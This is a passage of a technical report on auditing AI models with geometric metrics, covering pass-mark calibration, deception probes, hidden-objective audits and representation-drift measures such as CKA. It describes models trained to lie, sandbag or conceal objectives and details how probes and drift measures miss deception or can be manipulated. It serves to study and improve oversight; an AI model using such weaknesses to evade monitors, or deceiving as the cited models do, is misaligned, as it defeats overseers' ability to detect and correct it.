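P(metric ≤ τ, given that the model is faulty) ≤ δ

This probability depends on the scores that faulty models get, so an auditor can't work it out from the definition of the metric. Measuring those scores requires reference models, whose quality the auditor already knows. Tan and colleagues outline a three-step calibration for directional sharpness.

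1. Collect a small set of models of known quality for the task family in question.
2. Choose a τ that separates the sound models from the faulty ones at an acceptable level of risk.
3. Apply that τ to new models from the same task family.

They describe having to choose a threshold as a limitation of every metric-based certification method, and say the aim is not to find a universal constant.

The second step requires balancing false passes against false fails. Suppose sound models score 2 on average and faulty models score 5, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

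| Pass mark τ | False-pass rate | False-fail rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 3.36 | 5% | 8.8% |
| 2.67 | 1% | 25% |
| 1.91 | 0.1% | 54% |

This metric ranks a sound model above a faulty one 98% of the time, which is good by the standards of the field. But with a risk limit of 0.1%, the test would fail more than half of all sound models. An authority that wants a strict limit must either find a metric that separates sound models from faulty ones much better or accept that many sound models will fail. It should look at a table like this one before it chooses δ.

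The authority must also specify which probability it is limiting. The false-pass rate is the share of faulty models that pass. The public may instead care about the share of passed models that are faulty, which depends on how common faults are. If the false-pass and false-fail rates are both 10% and half of all submitted models are faulty, as in TrojAI, one in ten of the models that pass is faulty. If only 5% of submitted models are faulty, the figure is about one in 170. The false-pass rate is easier to put into a standard because auditors can estimate it without knowing how common faults are.

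### How many reference models are enough

Tan and colleagues suggest a small calibration set, but a small set can't support a low risk limit. If an auditor tests n randomly chosen faulty models and none of them passes, the highest false-pass rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Faulty models tested, none passing | False-pass rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 4 | 52.7% |
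| 13 | 20.6% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Even if Tan and colleagues had fixed a pass mark beforehand and all thirteen of their faulty models had failed, the false-pass rate could still be as high as about one in five. For the four backdoored models alone, it could be as high as one in two. Showing that the rate is below 1% would require testing 299 faulty models with no false passes, or 473 with one. TrojAI's 194 large language models would be too few, even counting the sound ones.

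The same formula applies if the auditor sets the pass mark τ just below the lowest score among the faulty reference models. A new faulty model then passes only if it scores lower than all n reference models, which happens with probability 1/(n + 1) on average. The auditor has to fix the rule, the metric and all its settings before seeing any scores. An auditor who tries several layers or batch sizes and keeps the one that best separates the reference models can no longer rely on the formula.

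This rule makes the mark stricter as the set grows, because a larger set is more likely to include a faulty model with an unusually low score. In the example with averages of 2 and 5, the lowest of 299 faulty models would typically score about 2.2, and a mark there would fail around 43% of sound models. An auditor who knew the two bell curves exactly could guarantee the same 1% false-pass rate while failing only 25%. The auditor also needs sound reference models to measure false fails, and the same numbers apply. If none of 20 sound models fails, the false-fail rate could still be 13.9%.

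All of this assumes that the reference models are a random sample of the faults that matter. That may be roughly true of accidents, such as wrong labels, if auditors collect real cases, but it is not true of sabotage, because an attacker can choose a kind of fault that the reference set lacks. Training 299 networks with the same backdoor and different random seeds would establish the false-pass rate for that backdoor only. The number of kinds of fault therefore matters as much as the number of models, and no formula can account for a kind that nobody has thought of.

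### Why one pass mark may not fit all models

Tan and colleagues restrict a pass mark to one task family. Their results suggest that the family may need to be narrower, because a mark that suits ResNets could fail VGG networks that are sound. A different kind of metric provides more direct evidence.

In *More Data, Worse Decisions?*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) study what happens when a developer combines two sources of data. They freeze a trained network's representation and fit a linear output layer to each source separately, then to both together. Sometimes both separate models rank action A above action B, but the combined model ranks B above A. To predict these reversals, they compute each source's Gram matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of features occurs together in the data. They divide each matrix by its overall size and measure the distance between the scaled matrices.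 This distance, or mismatch, is 0 if the original matrices are proportional and at most √2.

In a controlled experiment, more preferences were reversed as the mismatch rose. The correlation between mismatch and the share of preferences that survived was −0.903, and that share fell below half when the mismatch reached 1.07. In further experiments with other numbers of features and data points, it fell below half at mismatches between 1.21 and 1.275. A pass mark of 1.07, based on the first experiment, would have failed a model in a simulated bidding task where the average mismatch was 1.198 but 98.2% of the shared preferences survived.

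Yan and colleagues also split two other data sets, one on credit-card defaults and one on heart disease, into two sources each, and found similar mismatch in both. In one split of the credit data, 99.91% of preferences survived, compared with 89.22% in one split of the heart data. If a standard required 95%, no pass mark on mismatch could reliably separate these two cases. Yan and colleagues conclude that mismatch is useful for deciding what to audit first but can't predict failure on its own.

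A family should therefore include only models that share the same link between metric and target property, and auditors have to establish this by experiment. Each family needs its own reference models, so five families with 299 faulty models each would require 1,495 faulty models. A model with a new architecture would belong to no family, so no calibrated pass mark would apply to it. Comparing a model with its own earlier version avoids some of this difficulty, as a later section explains.

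### A precedent from banking

Banking supervisors have dealt with a similar problem since 1996. A bank's risk model forecasts a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days. Supervisors check the model by counting exceptions, the days out of 250 on which the bank lost more than the forecast. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, puts a model in the green zone for up to four exceptions, the yellow zone for five to nine, and the red zone for ten or more.

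A correct model has 2.5 exceptions on average, but chance alone sometimes produces many more. If the days are independent, the binomial distribution gives the probability that a correct model falls in each zone.

| True rate of exceptions | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |

A correct model leaves the green zone about 11% of the time but almost never reaches the red zone. If supervisors used a single cut-off and failed models at five exceptions, they would fail about 11% of correct models. If they set it at ten, they would pass 97% of models that have twice as many exceptions as they should. The yellow zone lets them avoid both errors by treating the evidence as inconclusive, asking the bank for an explanation and requiring it to hold more capital in the meantime.

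The green zone is still lenient, since a model with twice the permitted rate falls in it 44% of the time. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because bad days on financial markets tend to cluster.

Supervisors can calculate these probabilities because the bank's model predicts a frequency, which they can test against each trading day's result. A geometric audit has no comparable series of outcomes for the model being audited. Auditors would have to set its zones using the scores of reference models and the metric's measurement error, so the zones would be less certain than Basel's.

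### A third verdict: undecided

A geometric standard should also allow a third verdict, "undecided", because an audit can end without enough evidence to show whether a model is sound or faulty. With only two verdicts, the auditor would have to record that lack of evidence as a pass or a fail.

RoMA already produces such cases. It returns "Fail" if the confidence values don't follow a bell curve even after the transformation. This means that the method can't calculate a score, not that the model has failed. Levy and Perl report that this often happens with language models when the test replaces single characters to imitate typing errors. RoMA's estimates can still be accurate in these cases. In two comparisons with exact counts, it gave 94.44% and 93.94%, where the true values were 94.61% and 93.84%. Levy and Perl still say that such results can't support a formal certificate.

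They suggest either counting exactly, which is possible only when the set of inputs is small enough, or redefining the range of variations until the values do follow a bell curve. For example, an auditor could test substitutions of similar meaning instead of typing errors, but the certificate would then not cover typing errors, which users will still make. Levy and Perl say that the certificate should list the parts of the range it leaves out, for which the verdict remains undecided.

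Some mathematical guarantees work in only one direction. Yan and colleagues derive a certificate that guarantees a preference will survive when the developer combines the data. It depends on the mismatch, how strongly each source supports the preference, and several other quantities. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a preference that doesn't meet it is "uncertified", and they test it empirically instead of declaring it unstable.

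This distinction matters a great deal in practice. The certificate requires the mismatch to be smaller than

λ₀ · (size of the smaller Gram matrix / size of the larger)

where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of the two normalised matrices. The squares of that average's eigenvalues add up to at most 1, so with H features λ₀ can't exceed 1/√H. With 64 features, the mismatch would have to be below 0.125, and it must be below 1 in every case. The average in the bidding task was 1.198, with little variation between runs, so the certificate couldn't apply there at all. An auditor who treated "uncertified" as "fail" would have failed every preference in a task where 98.2% of them survived. Yan and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how often the certificate applies.

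For a metric with a calibrated scale, the third verdict requires two marks instead of one. In the example with averages of 2 and 5, a standard could pass models that score below 2.67 and fail those above 4.33. Only 1% of faulty models would pass and 1% of sound models would fail, while about 24% of each group would be undecided. With a single mark, keeping false passes to 1% of faulty models meant failing a quarter of sound models. Most of those sound models would now get a further test, which might clear them.

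An undecided verdict must not become a pass by default. The standard should specify what happens next, such as a larger sample, a different test or restricted use, and what happens if the model is still undecided afterwards. It should fix the number of further tests in advance, because repeated attempts give a faulty model more chances to pass by luck. Auditors should also publish how often they return an undecided verdict, because a test that leaves most models undecided is of little use even though it makes few mistakes.

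### Measurement error near the pass mark

Even with a well-calibrated mark, the verdict on a borderline model can depend on chance, because two properly run tests can draw different samples and disagree. Levy and Perl write that repeating a test with the same δ and ε "either confirms or defeats the original certificate", but for such a model one contrary result doesn't prove that the original was wrong.

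Directional sharpness is a clear example, because it is a standard deviation calculated from only a few values, normally ten. If these values were independent and followed a bell curve, a standard deviation calculated from T of them would have a relative error of about

1 / √(2(T − 1))

This comes to 24% for ten rounds and 35% for five. A model whose long-run value is 4 would often score as low as 3 or as high as 5, depending on the random seed. Tan and colleagues don't report this variation.

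An auditor can allow for this error by passing only models that score below the mark by a safe margin, failing only those that score above it by a safe margin, and leaving the rest undecided. With a mark of 3, ten rounds and 95% confidence on each side, scores between about 1.8 and 4.1 would be undecided. Averaging over 25 seeds would narrow this range to about 2.8 to 3.2. Tan and colleagues measured a runtime of 0.45 seconds for one calculation, so 25 would take about 11 seconds. The public seed in their scheme keeps a provider from searching for a favourable one, but it doesn't make a single draw more accurate.

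Some metrics depend on which data points are neighbours, and small errors in the data can change that. In *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*, Maity (2026) works out when this can happen in audits that compare a model's prediction for each person with its predictions for the k most similar people. A large difference suggests unfair treatment. If noise or rounding changes who counts as similar, the audit result can change even though the model is the same.

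Maity's argument begins with the gap γ between a person's most distant neighbour and the nearest person who is not a neighbour. If every data point moves by at most ε, the distance between any two points changes by at most 2ε. The most distant neighbour can therefore move away by 2ε while the nearest outsider comes closer by 2ε, so the gap shrinks by at most 4ε. If

γ > 4ε

the neighbours can't change, and neither can that person's result. Maity shows with three points on a line that the gap can shrink by exactly 4ε, so no smaller multiple of ε would be safe in general. If the gap is smaller than 4ε, the neighbours may or may not change, which is another case for the undecided verdict.

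For these uncertain cases, Maity defines audit volatility as the average change in a person's result over repeated disturbances of the data. It directly estimates measurement error, and an auditor could use it to set the width of the undecided range. If the audit averages over ten neighbours and each comparison gives a value between 0 and 1, replacing one neighbour changes the result by at most 0.1. A score of 0.85 would then stay above a pass mark of 0.7 but could drop below 0.8.

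Maity tested the theory with a simple classifier on three standard data sets, covering income, bank marketing and criminal reoffending. With random disturbances of up to 0.05, the gap never shrank by more than 0.047, compared with a theoretical maximum of 0.2. A limit based on the worst case will therefore leave many results undecided even though random noise would hardly ever change them. Results were also more stable when the audit combined comparisons using the median, or an average that leaves out extreme values, than when it used only the worst comparison.

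The condition γ > 4ε holds for any measure of distance, so it also applies to the nearest-neighbour graphs that Hazratian and Zia build from activations. If every image's gap exceeds 4ε, rounding errors of up to ε in the activations can't change which images the graph connects. The errors can still change the weights of the connections, and an auditor would have to measure how much this affects the score.

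## Probes for deception and hidden objectives

An auditor can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's activations, to flag each response that looks deceptive. The auditor can then count the flags, much as banking supervisors count exceptions to a bank's daily risk forecasts. The probe's cut-off applies to single responses, so a standard for whole models also needs a limit on the number of flags.

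### A direction and a cut-off

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces a vector of activations h for every token. A linear probe consists of a vector w, with one entry per activation, and a number b. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, writes the probability of deception as

P = σ(w·h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and w·h measures how far the activations lie along it. The cut-off is a flat boundary at right angles to w, and the probe flags everything beyond it. Raising the cut-off slides the boundary along w, which reduces false alarms but misses more lies.

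Changing the activations at right angles to w does not affect the probe's output. With two neurons and w = (0.6, 0.8), the activations (5, 0) and (13, −6) are ten units apart, but w·h is 3 for both. If honest and deceptive responses differed only in this way, no cut-off on this probe could separate them.

Rotating the activations without rotating w changes the scores, so a stored direction is not a geometric invariant. Researchers therefore usually train a new probe for each model, and a standard would have to specify the training procedure instead of the direction. That procedure includes the training examples, the layer, the method for combining token scores into one score per response, and the cut-off.

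### The 2025 deception probe

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues introduced the best-known deception probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), using Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. Cooney, Africa and Irving reimplemented the method at the UK AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* (2026).

1. Instruct the model to be honest in one case and dishonest in the other, and attach the same factual statements to both instructions.
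2. Record the activations at one layer and find the direction that best separates the two cases.
3. Score a new response by averaging over its tokens.
4. Set the cut-off so that the probe flags 1% of responses to ordinary requests, taken from a data set called Alpaca.

The test scenarios included role-play, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and insider trading. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes the insider-trading scenario, in which the model plays a trading bot that receives a tip it is not allowed to use. If it trades anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that the probe reached AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 and caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate.

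Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the detection rate on role-play only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The method as described averages the scores within each response before setting the cut-off, but the code pooled the token scores from all the ordinary responses and set the cut-off at their 99th percentile. With the corrected cut-off, the detection rate fell from 96% to 73.2%.

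Pooling tokens across responses can set the cut-off too low. Suppose 95 ordinary responses have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and five have two tokens each, all scoring 1. Only 0.1% of the tokens score 1, so the 99th percentile of the pooled tokens is 0. A probe that flags every response scoring above 0 then flags 5% of ordinary responses instead of 1%. In the real case, the probe caught fewer lies with the corrected cut-off, so that cut-off must have been higher than the original. With the original cut-off, the probe therefore probably flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses.

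The choice of layer is similarly uncertain. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), who tested this probe and others in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, normally picked the earliest layer with the best results on held-out training data. For the 2025 probe, that rule would have selected layer 4, but they used layer 22 because it did best on a separate set of role-play examples. In Kumar's tests on a Gemma 3 model with 34 layers, the 95% confidence interval for the best layer ran from 1 to 32.

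Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues themselves warned that small changes, such as a different layer, could greatly alter the share of deceptive responses caught. They also emphasised that such probes were not robust enough to serve as the only defence, as Mahadik and Skapars (2026) recount in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*

### High AUCs with few detections

As with backdoor detectors, a probe with a high AUC can still miss most lies at a strict cut-off. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.979 for a probe that looks for falsified information in the work of AI agents. The probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification at a false-positive rate of 2%, and 18.9% at a rate of 1%. It used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed transcripts of runs by Google's Gemini, so a probe on Gemini's own activations might give different results.

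Cooney and colleagues found a larger drop with models they had trained to lie. They fine-tuned 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female. One version used feminine grammar when it translated the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Its chain of thought, or written reasoning, included both the belief and the plan to deny it.

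| Detector | Balanced accuracy, models told to lie | Balanced accuracy, models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses cleared, so guessing gives 0.5. The figures are medians. A fourth detector, a language model that judged the chain of thought, scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues caution that they kept only responses whose chain of thought revealed the hidden belief, which favours this detector.

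The 2025 probe still had a median AUC of 0.75 on these models. If the scores for lies and honest responses follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with that AUC catches only about 9% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.54. The strict cut-off could therefore explain most of the near-chance result. Relaxing it would catch more lies but also flag many more honest responses.

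The 2025 probe also did poorly when Cooney and colleagues induced the same gender secret with a prompt instead of training, so training is not the only cause of its failure. The probe on the "did you lie?" answer kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 in that test, so fine-tuning probably explains its later drop.

Probes did better in a more natural setting. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese language models that often make false statements about politically sensitive topics but sometimes answer correctly. Asking the censored model to classify its own responses was nearly as accurate as using an uncensored model. Probes trained on unrelated true and false statements were about as accurate as this self-classification.

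### What a deception probe detects

A probe's training examples may differ in more than honesty, and the probe can learn any of those differences. Kumar instructed Gemma 3 models to give false answers and trained probes to distinguish these responses from honest ones. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model answered correctly despite the instruction. The probe detected these examples about as well as the real lies, with AUCs of 0.998 and 1.000 on the largest model. It therefore seems to detect the instruction to deceive, or an intention that the instruction produces, whether or not the answer is false.

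Von Klinski and colleagues tested this problem by having three language models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Most existing probes could distinguish the true answers from the false ones. But the two kinds of answer followed different system prompts, the instructions at the start of a conversation, so a probe could tell them apart by the prompt alone. When the researchers placed both answers after the flat-earther's prompt, several probes did worse than chance.

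They also built a test in which the correct answer breaks a formatting rule. The model is told to add 7 and 6 and give the result in square brackets, and the probe scores a correct "(13)" and an incorrect "[11]". A probe that has learned to detect obedience instead of truth will score the wrong answer higher. The table shows the AUCs of four probes for ranking true answers above false ones on Llama 3.3 70B.

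| Probe and its training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Formatting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 probe, honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| 2025 probe, role-play examples | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Cooney and colleagues, "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe on examples in which obeying the system prompt meant giving a false answer. They note that its perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising, because they designed the training data to remove that shortcut. Its improvement with identical prompts is better evidence, but other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe passed the formatting test and two similar ones almost perfectly but had an AUC of only 0.171 when both answers followed the same prompt.

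Probes also transfer poorly between kinds of deception. Kumar trained and tested probes on three data sets. The AUC was at least 0.98 when the training and test data came from the same set, but ranged from 0.147 to 0.874 when they came from different sets. Changing the style, for example by asking the model to talk like a pirate, reduced the largest model's probe to chance. Adding four styles to the training data raised the average AUC on four other styles to 0.983, so more varied training data can fix at least this weakness.

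Kumar concludes that no single direction represents deception, partly because the activations' main direction of variation gives AUCs of only 0.61 to 0.80. But the direction in which activations vary most may not be the best one for separating lies from honest answers. The full probe, which also uses a single direction, had an AUC of at least 0.998. The failures across data sets are stronger evidence that different kinds of deception need different directions.

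The activations may still contain a direction that transfers. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on the role-play data from the 2025 study, using the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The AUC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two versions of the insider-trading scenario and 0.606 on sandbagging. When they limited the probe to 8 to 15 of the activations' main directions, chosen using labelled examples from the new scenario, the AUC on sandbagging rose to 0.832. It rose only to 0.662 when a language model chose the directions from descriptions, without seeing the new scenario. An auditor with no examples of the deception in question would also have to choose directions without them.

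Sparse autoencoders, another tool for detecting deception, are networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. If they do, an auditor could look for features related to deception without training a probe for it. Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes on practical tasks, and another that reached a similar conclusion about using automatically labelled features to detect deception.

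### From flagged responses to a verdict on a model

Suppose an auditor collects 10,000 independent responses and uses a probe with a false-positive rate of 1%. An honest model gets 100 flags on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. A standard that fails every model with more than 123 flags fails about 1% of honest models.

If a share q of the responses is deceptive and the probe catches 95% of these, the expected number of flags is

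10,000 × [0.01(1 − q) + 0.95q] = 100 + 9,400q

| Share of deceptive responses | Expected flags | Chance that the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.05% | 105 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 109 | 8% |
| 0.25% | 124 | 49% |
| 0.5% | 147 | 99% |

The test usually catches a model that deceives in one response out of 200, but usually misses a model that deceives in one out of 2,000. At the lower rate, only five of the 10,000 responses are deceptive, and five extra flags could easily be due to chance. At that rate, a model that writes a million responses a day would still produce 500 deceptive ones.

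The limit of 123 was chosen to control false fails, not the false passes that the risk limit δ concerns. With δ at 1%, a pass would rule out deception only if it occurs in about 0.5% of responses or more. Even that depends on the detection rate. A model that deceives in 0.5% of responses would fail about 89% of the time at the corrected rate of 73.2%, but only 8% of the time at the 18.9% rate in *AgentDecept*.

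The most important assumption is that the false-positive rate stays at 1% on the auditor's inputs. If it rises to 1.3%, an honest model gets 130 flags on average and fails about 72% of the time. If it drops to 0.7%, a model that deceives in 0.5% of responses fails only about 22% of the time. Researchers often set the cut-off on ordinary Alpaca requests, but an auditor would use prompts designed to elicit deception, and the false-positive rate could easily be different on those prompts.

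The false-positive rate is uncertain even if the inputs are of the same kind. If the auditor sets the cut-off using 1,000 ordinary responses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. Averaged over this uncertainty, about one in five honest models would get more than 123 flags. The set of ordinary responses used to set the cut-off therefore has to be much larger than the set under test.

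The responses must also be independent. If the auditor used 1,000 prompts with ten near-identical versions of each, and the probe flagged either all ten responses or none, an honest model would fail about 21% of the time.

Collecting more responses helps only up to a point. Detecting deception in 0.05% of responses as reliably as the original test detects it in 0.5% would take about a million responses. In a sample of that size, a rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.05% would add about 500 flags, slightly more than the deception itself would add.

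An auditor can learn more by examining the flagged responses than by counting them. Mahadik and Skapars note that developers mostly use probes as a first filter, which passes suspicious responses to a slower and more expensive classifier. In the example with 0.5% deception, about a third of the 147 flagged responses are deceptive. A reviewer who could recognise deception would soon find some, and those findings wouldn't depend on knowing the exact false-positive rate.

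### Searching for a planted objective

A model could also have a hidden objective, a goal that its developer did not intend and that it conceals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could find one. They trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever reward models rate highly, even where those ratings are mistaken, and to deny having this goal. Reward models score a language model's responses during training. Teams that did not know the objective then searched for it.

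Seth and Sankarapu report that the teams with interpretability tools did materially better than the team without access to data, so deeper access helped in this case. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools, because the teams also differed in their access to data. A search like this also has no clear pass mark, since a team that finds nothing may have missed the objective.

Asking a model about its goals is not a reliable alternative. Cooney and colleagues asked 22 yes/no questions of an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B and a version with a similar planted objective. The ordinary model falsely answered that it had a hidden objective. The modified model correctly answered that it had one, but answered no to several accurate descriptions of it. It also answered that it had a secret plan to take over the world, which nobody had trained into it.

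### What planted examples can establish

Planted examples let researchers measure how often a detector misses a known fault. For lie detectors, researchers must also show that the model believes its statement is false. A model trained to deny a fact may have come to believe the denial, or may produce it as a reflex. A probe that does not flag such a model may be correct, because the model may not be lying.

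Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight models that researchers had trained to deceive or hide something and found limited evidence that the models held the relevant beliefs. In one family, a model trained to treat the user as female assumed the user was male in 23% of new situations. Another family was trained to underperform unless given a password, and the researchers who trained it wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

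Role-play raises a similar problem. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario in which a guard hides a security breach from the US president. Gemini's reply was false, but it also described the guard's posture and steady voice, as a novelist would, so it is unclear whether a deception detector should flag it. The insider-trading scenario is ambiguous in the same way because the model may represent the whole situation as fiction.

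Cooney and colleagues checked what their own models believed by looking for those beliefs in the chain of thought and testing whether they affected behaviour in new situations. The models trained to do badly at maths reasoned about doing badly on 94% of new maths questions. But this check selects lies that can be detected in at least one way, so it cannot supply examples of a model that hides its beliefs everywhere, which is the case that worries auditors most.

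Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Casademunt and colleagues warn that training can confine an artificial behaviour to a small part of the model, where a detector finds it for reasons that don't apply to natural behaviours. A detector that misses a well-verified planted lie has a demonstrated weakness, but catching the lie is evidence only about lies of that kind.

### When a probe finds nothing

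A probe may find no deception because the model is honest, because the auditor's prompts never triggered the deception, or because the probe learned the wrong direction. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) demonstrates the last possibility with a game. The prompt tells a model the value of a secret bit, either 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite value.

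The true bit and the correct move are always the same with an ally and always opposite with a rival, so a probe trained only on ally conversations could be learning either one. Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B to play the game until it lied to every rival in the test. A probe trained only on ally conversations had an AUC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals, which means it ranked nearly every pair of cases the wrong way round. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations.

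An auditor with only the first probe might have concluded that the model no longer represented the truth. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing the two kinds of example. The prompt also stated the bit outright, so the probe may have detected a stored copy of it. No version of the training made the model lie reliably when it had to infer the bit, so that harder case remains untested.

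Jayabahu also found that retraining a probe can create differences that aren't in the model. Across 14 system prompts for the same Llama 3.1 8B, a probe retrained for each prompt gave AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single fixed probe gave AUCs from 0.875 to 1.000. For one prompt, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986 on the same conversations. Both were perfect on held-out conversations with allies, so checking them only on honest behaviour would not have shown which to trust.

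Cooney and colleagues argue that a lie detector used as one auditing tool among several needs only moderate accuracy, and can be useful even if it detects general misbehaviour instead of lying. A detector used to support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability" would have to be far more reliable, which they consider well out of reach. Seth and Sankarapu likewise argue that interpretability methods are not yet mature enough to verify on their own that a model has no hidden objectives. They say that methods such as system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, are designed to describe observable behaviour and compliance with procedures, and they propose adding probe results as supporting evidence.

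## Checking an updated model against the approved version

Developers keep changing models after approval. They fine-tune them, compress them or retrain them on new data. Instead of applying an absolute pass mark to each version, an auditor can compare the new version with the approved one. Both versions process the same inputs, the auditor records the activations at the same layer, and the new version keeps its approval if

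drift(approved version, new version) ≤ τ

Drift measures how much the two representations differ, and τ is now the threshold above which the new version needs another audit.

The approved version serves as the reference, so the auditor doesn't need to know what score a sound model of that family should get. However, the comparison can't reveal a fault that the approved version already had. The auditor must also keep the prompt the same, because a language model's activations depend on it. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to measure how much a system prompt changes a model's activations when the weights stay the same.

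### Centred kernel alignment

The most widely used measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks. Let X be the approved version's table of activations and Y the new version's, with each neuron's mean subtracted. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is again the square root of the sum of squared entries. The entries of YᵀX show how strongly each neuron in one version varies with each neuron in the other. CKA lies between 0 and 1, and the drift is 1 − CKA. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly scaling either representation doesn't affect it, nor does renumbering the neurons, but rescaling a single neuron does.

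Suppose a layer has two neurons and the auditor uses four inputs. In the approved version, the first neuron's centred activations are 2, −2, 0 and 0, and the second's are 0, 0, 1 and −1. One update sets the second neuron's activations to zero, so the model now gives the same output for the third and fourth inputs. Its CKA with the approved version is 64 / (√68 × 8) = 0.970. Another update halves the first neuron's activations and doubles its outgoing weights, which leaves the model's function unchanged. Its CKA with the approved version is 20 / (√68 × √8) = 0.857. Because the harmless update has the lower CKA, any threshold that flags the harmful update also flags the harmless one.

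Procrustes distance works better for this example. It scales both representations to the same overall size, rotates one to match the other as closely as possible, and measures the remaining difference. *Geometric Stability* (2026) converts this distance into a similarity score between 0 and 1, and drift is 1 minus that score.

| Update | Effect on the function | Drift by CKA | Drift by Procrustes |
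|---|---|---|---|
| Second neuron silenced | two inputs become indistinguishable | 0.030 | 0.106 |
| First neuron rescaled | none | 0.143 | 0.051 |

The difference arises because CKA works with squared variation, which gives the directions with the most variation even more influence. If the first neuron's activations in the approved version had been twice as large, silencing the second would have left CKA at 0.998.

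Other measures compare only neighbours. Jaccard similarity takes each input's k nearest neighbours in both versions and divides the number that appear in both by the number that appear in either. If eight of ten neighbours are the same, the result is 8/12, or 0.67. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows how this differs from CKA. If an update stretches long distances more than short ones but keeps all distances in the same order, every input keeps the same neighbours, but CKA changes.

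### Sensitivity and specificity

A drift measure should respond to changes that affect what a model does (sensitivity) and not to those that don't (specificity). *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) tested CKA, Procrustes distance and PWCCA for both properties.

The sensitivity test deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer one by one, starting with the smallest. The alarm level was the average distance between networks trained with different random seeds. As the deletions progressed, a linear probe classified the sentiment of sentences from what was left. Its accuracy started at 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

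| Measure | Directions deleted before the alarm | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

CKA therefore missed most of the damage. PWCCA was the most sensitive but failed on specificity. The PWCCA distance between the seventh layers of two networks that differed only in their random seed was larger than the distance between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network.

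Ding and colleagues then checked whether larger distances went with larger differences in behaviour. For 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned with different seeds, they compared each copy's distance from the best copy with the difference in accuracy between the two on one set of examples designed to defeat shortcuts. The rank correlation was 0.551 for Procrustes and 0.462 for CKA. On two other stress tests for language models and on corrupted images, no measure's correlation exceeded 0.25. Procrustes was the most consistent of the three measures, but none would have been much use to an auditor in these harder cases.

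CKA can also raise an alarm when nothing important has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving part of the data far enough in one direction can make CKA collapse. If a single input out of N moves, CKA approaches

(a/b) · √P / (N − 1)

where a is the squared length of that input's original activation vector, b is the average over all inputs, and P is the participation ratio. For 10,000 inputs, a ratio of 10 and an input of typical length, this is about 0.0003. The next layer doesn't notice the move if its weights are at right angles to the direction, so CKA can fall from 1 to almost 0 without any change in the model's predictions. Davari and colleagues also used optimisation to push CKA up or down while barely changing what the networks did.

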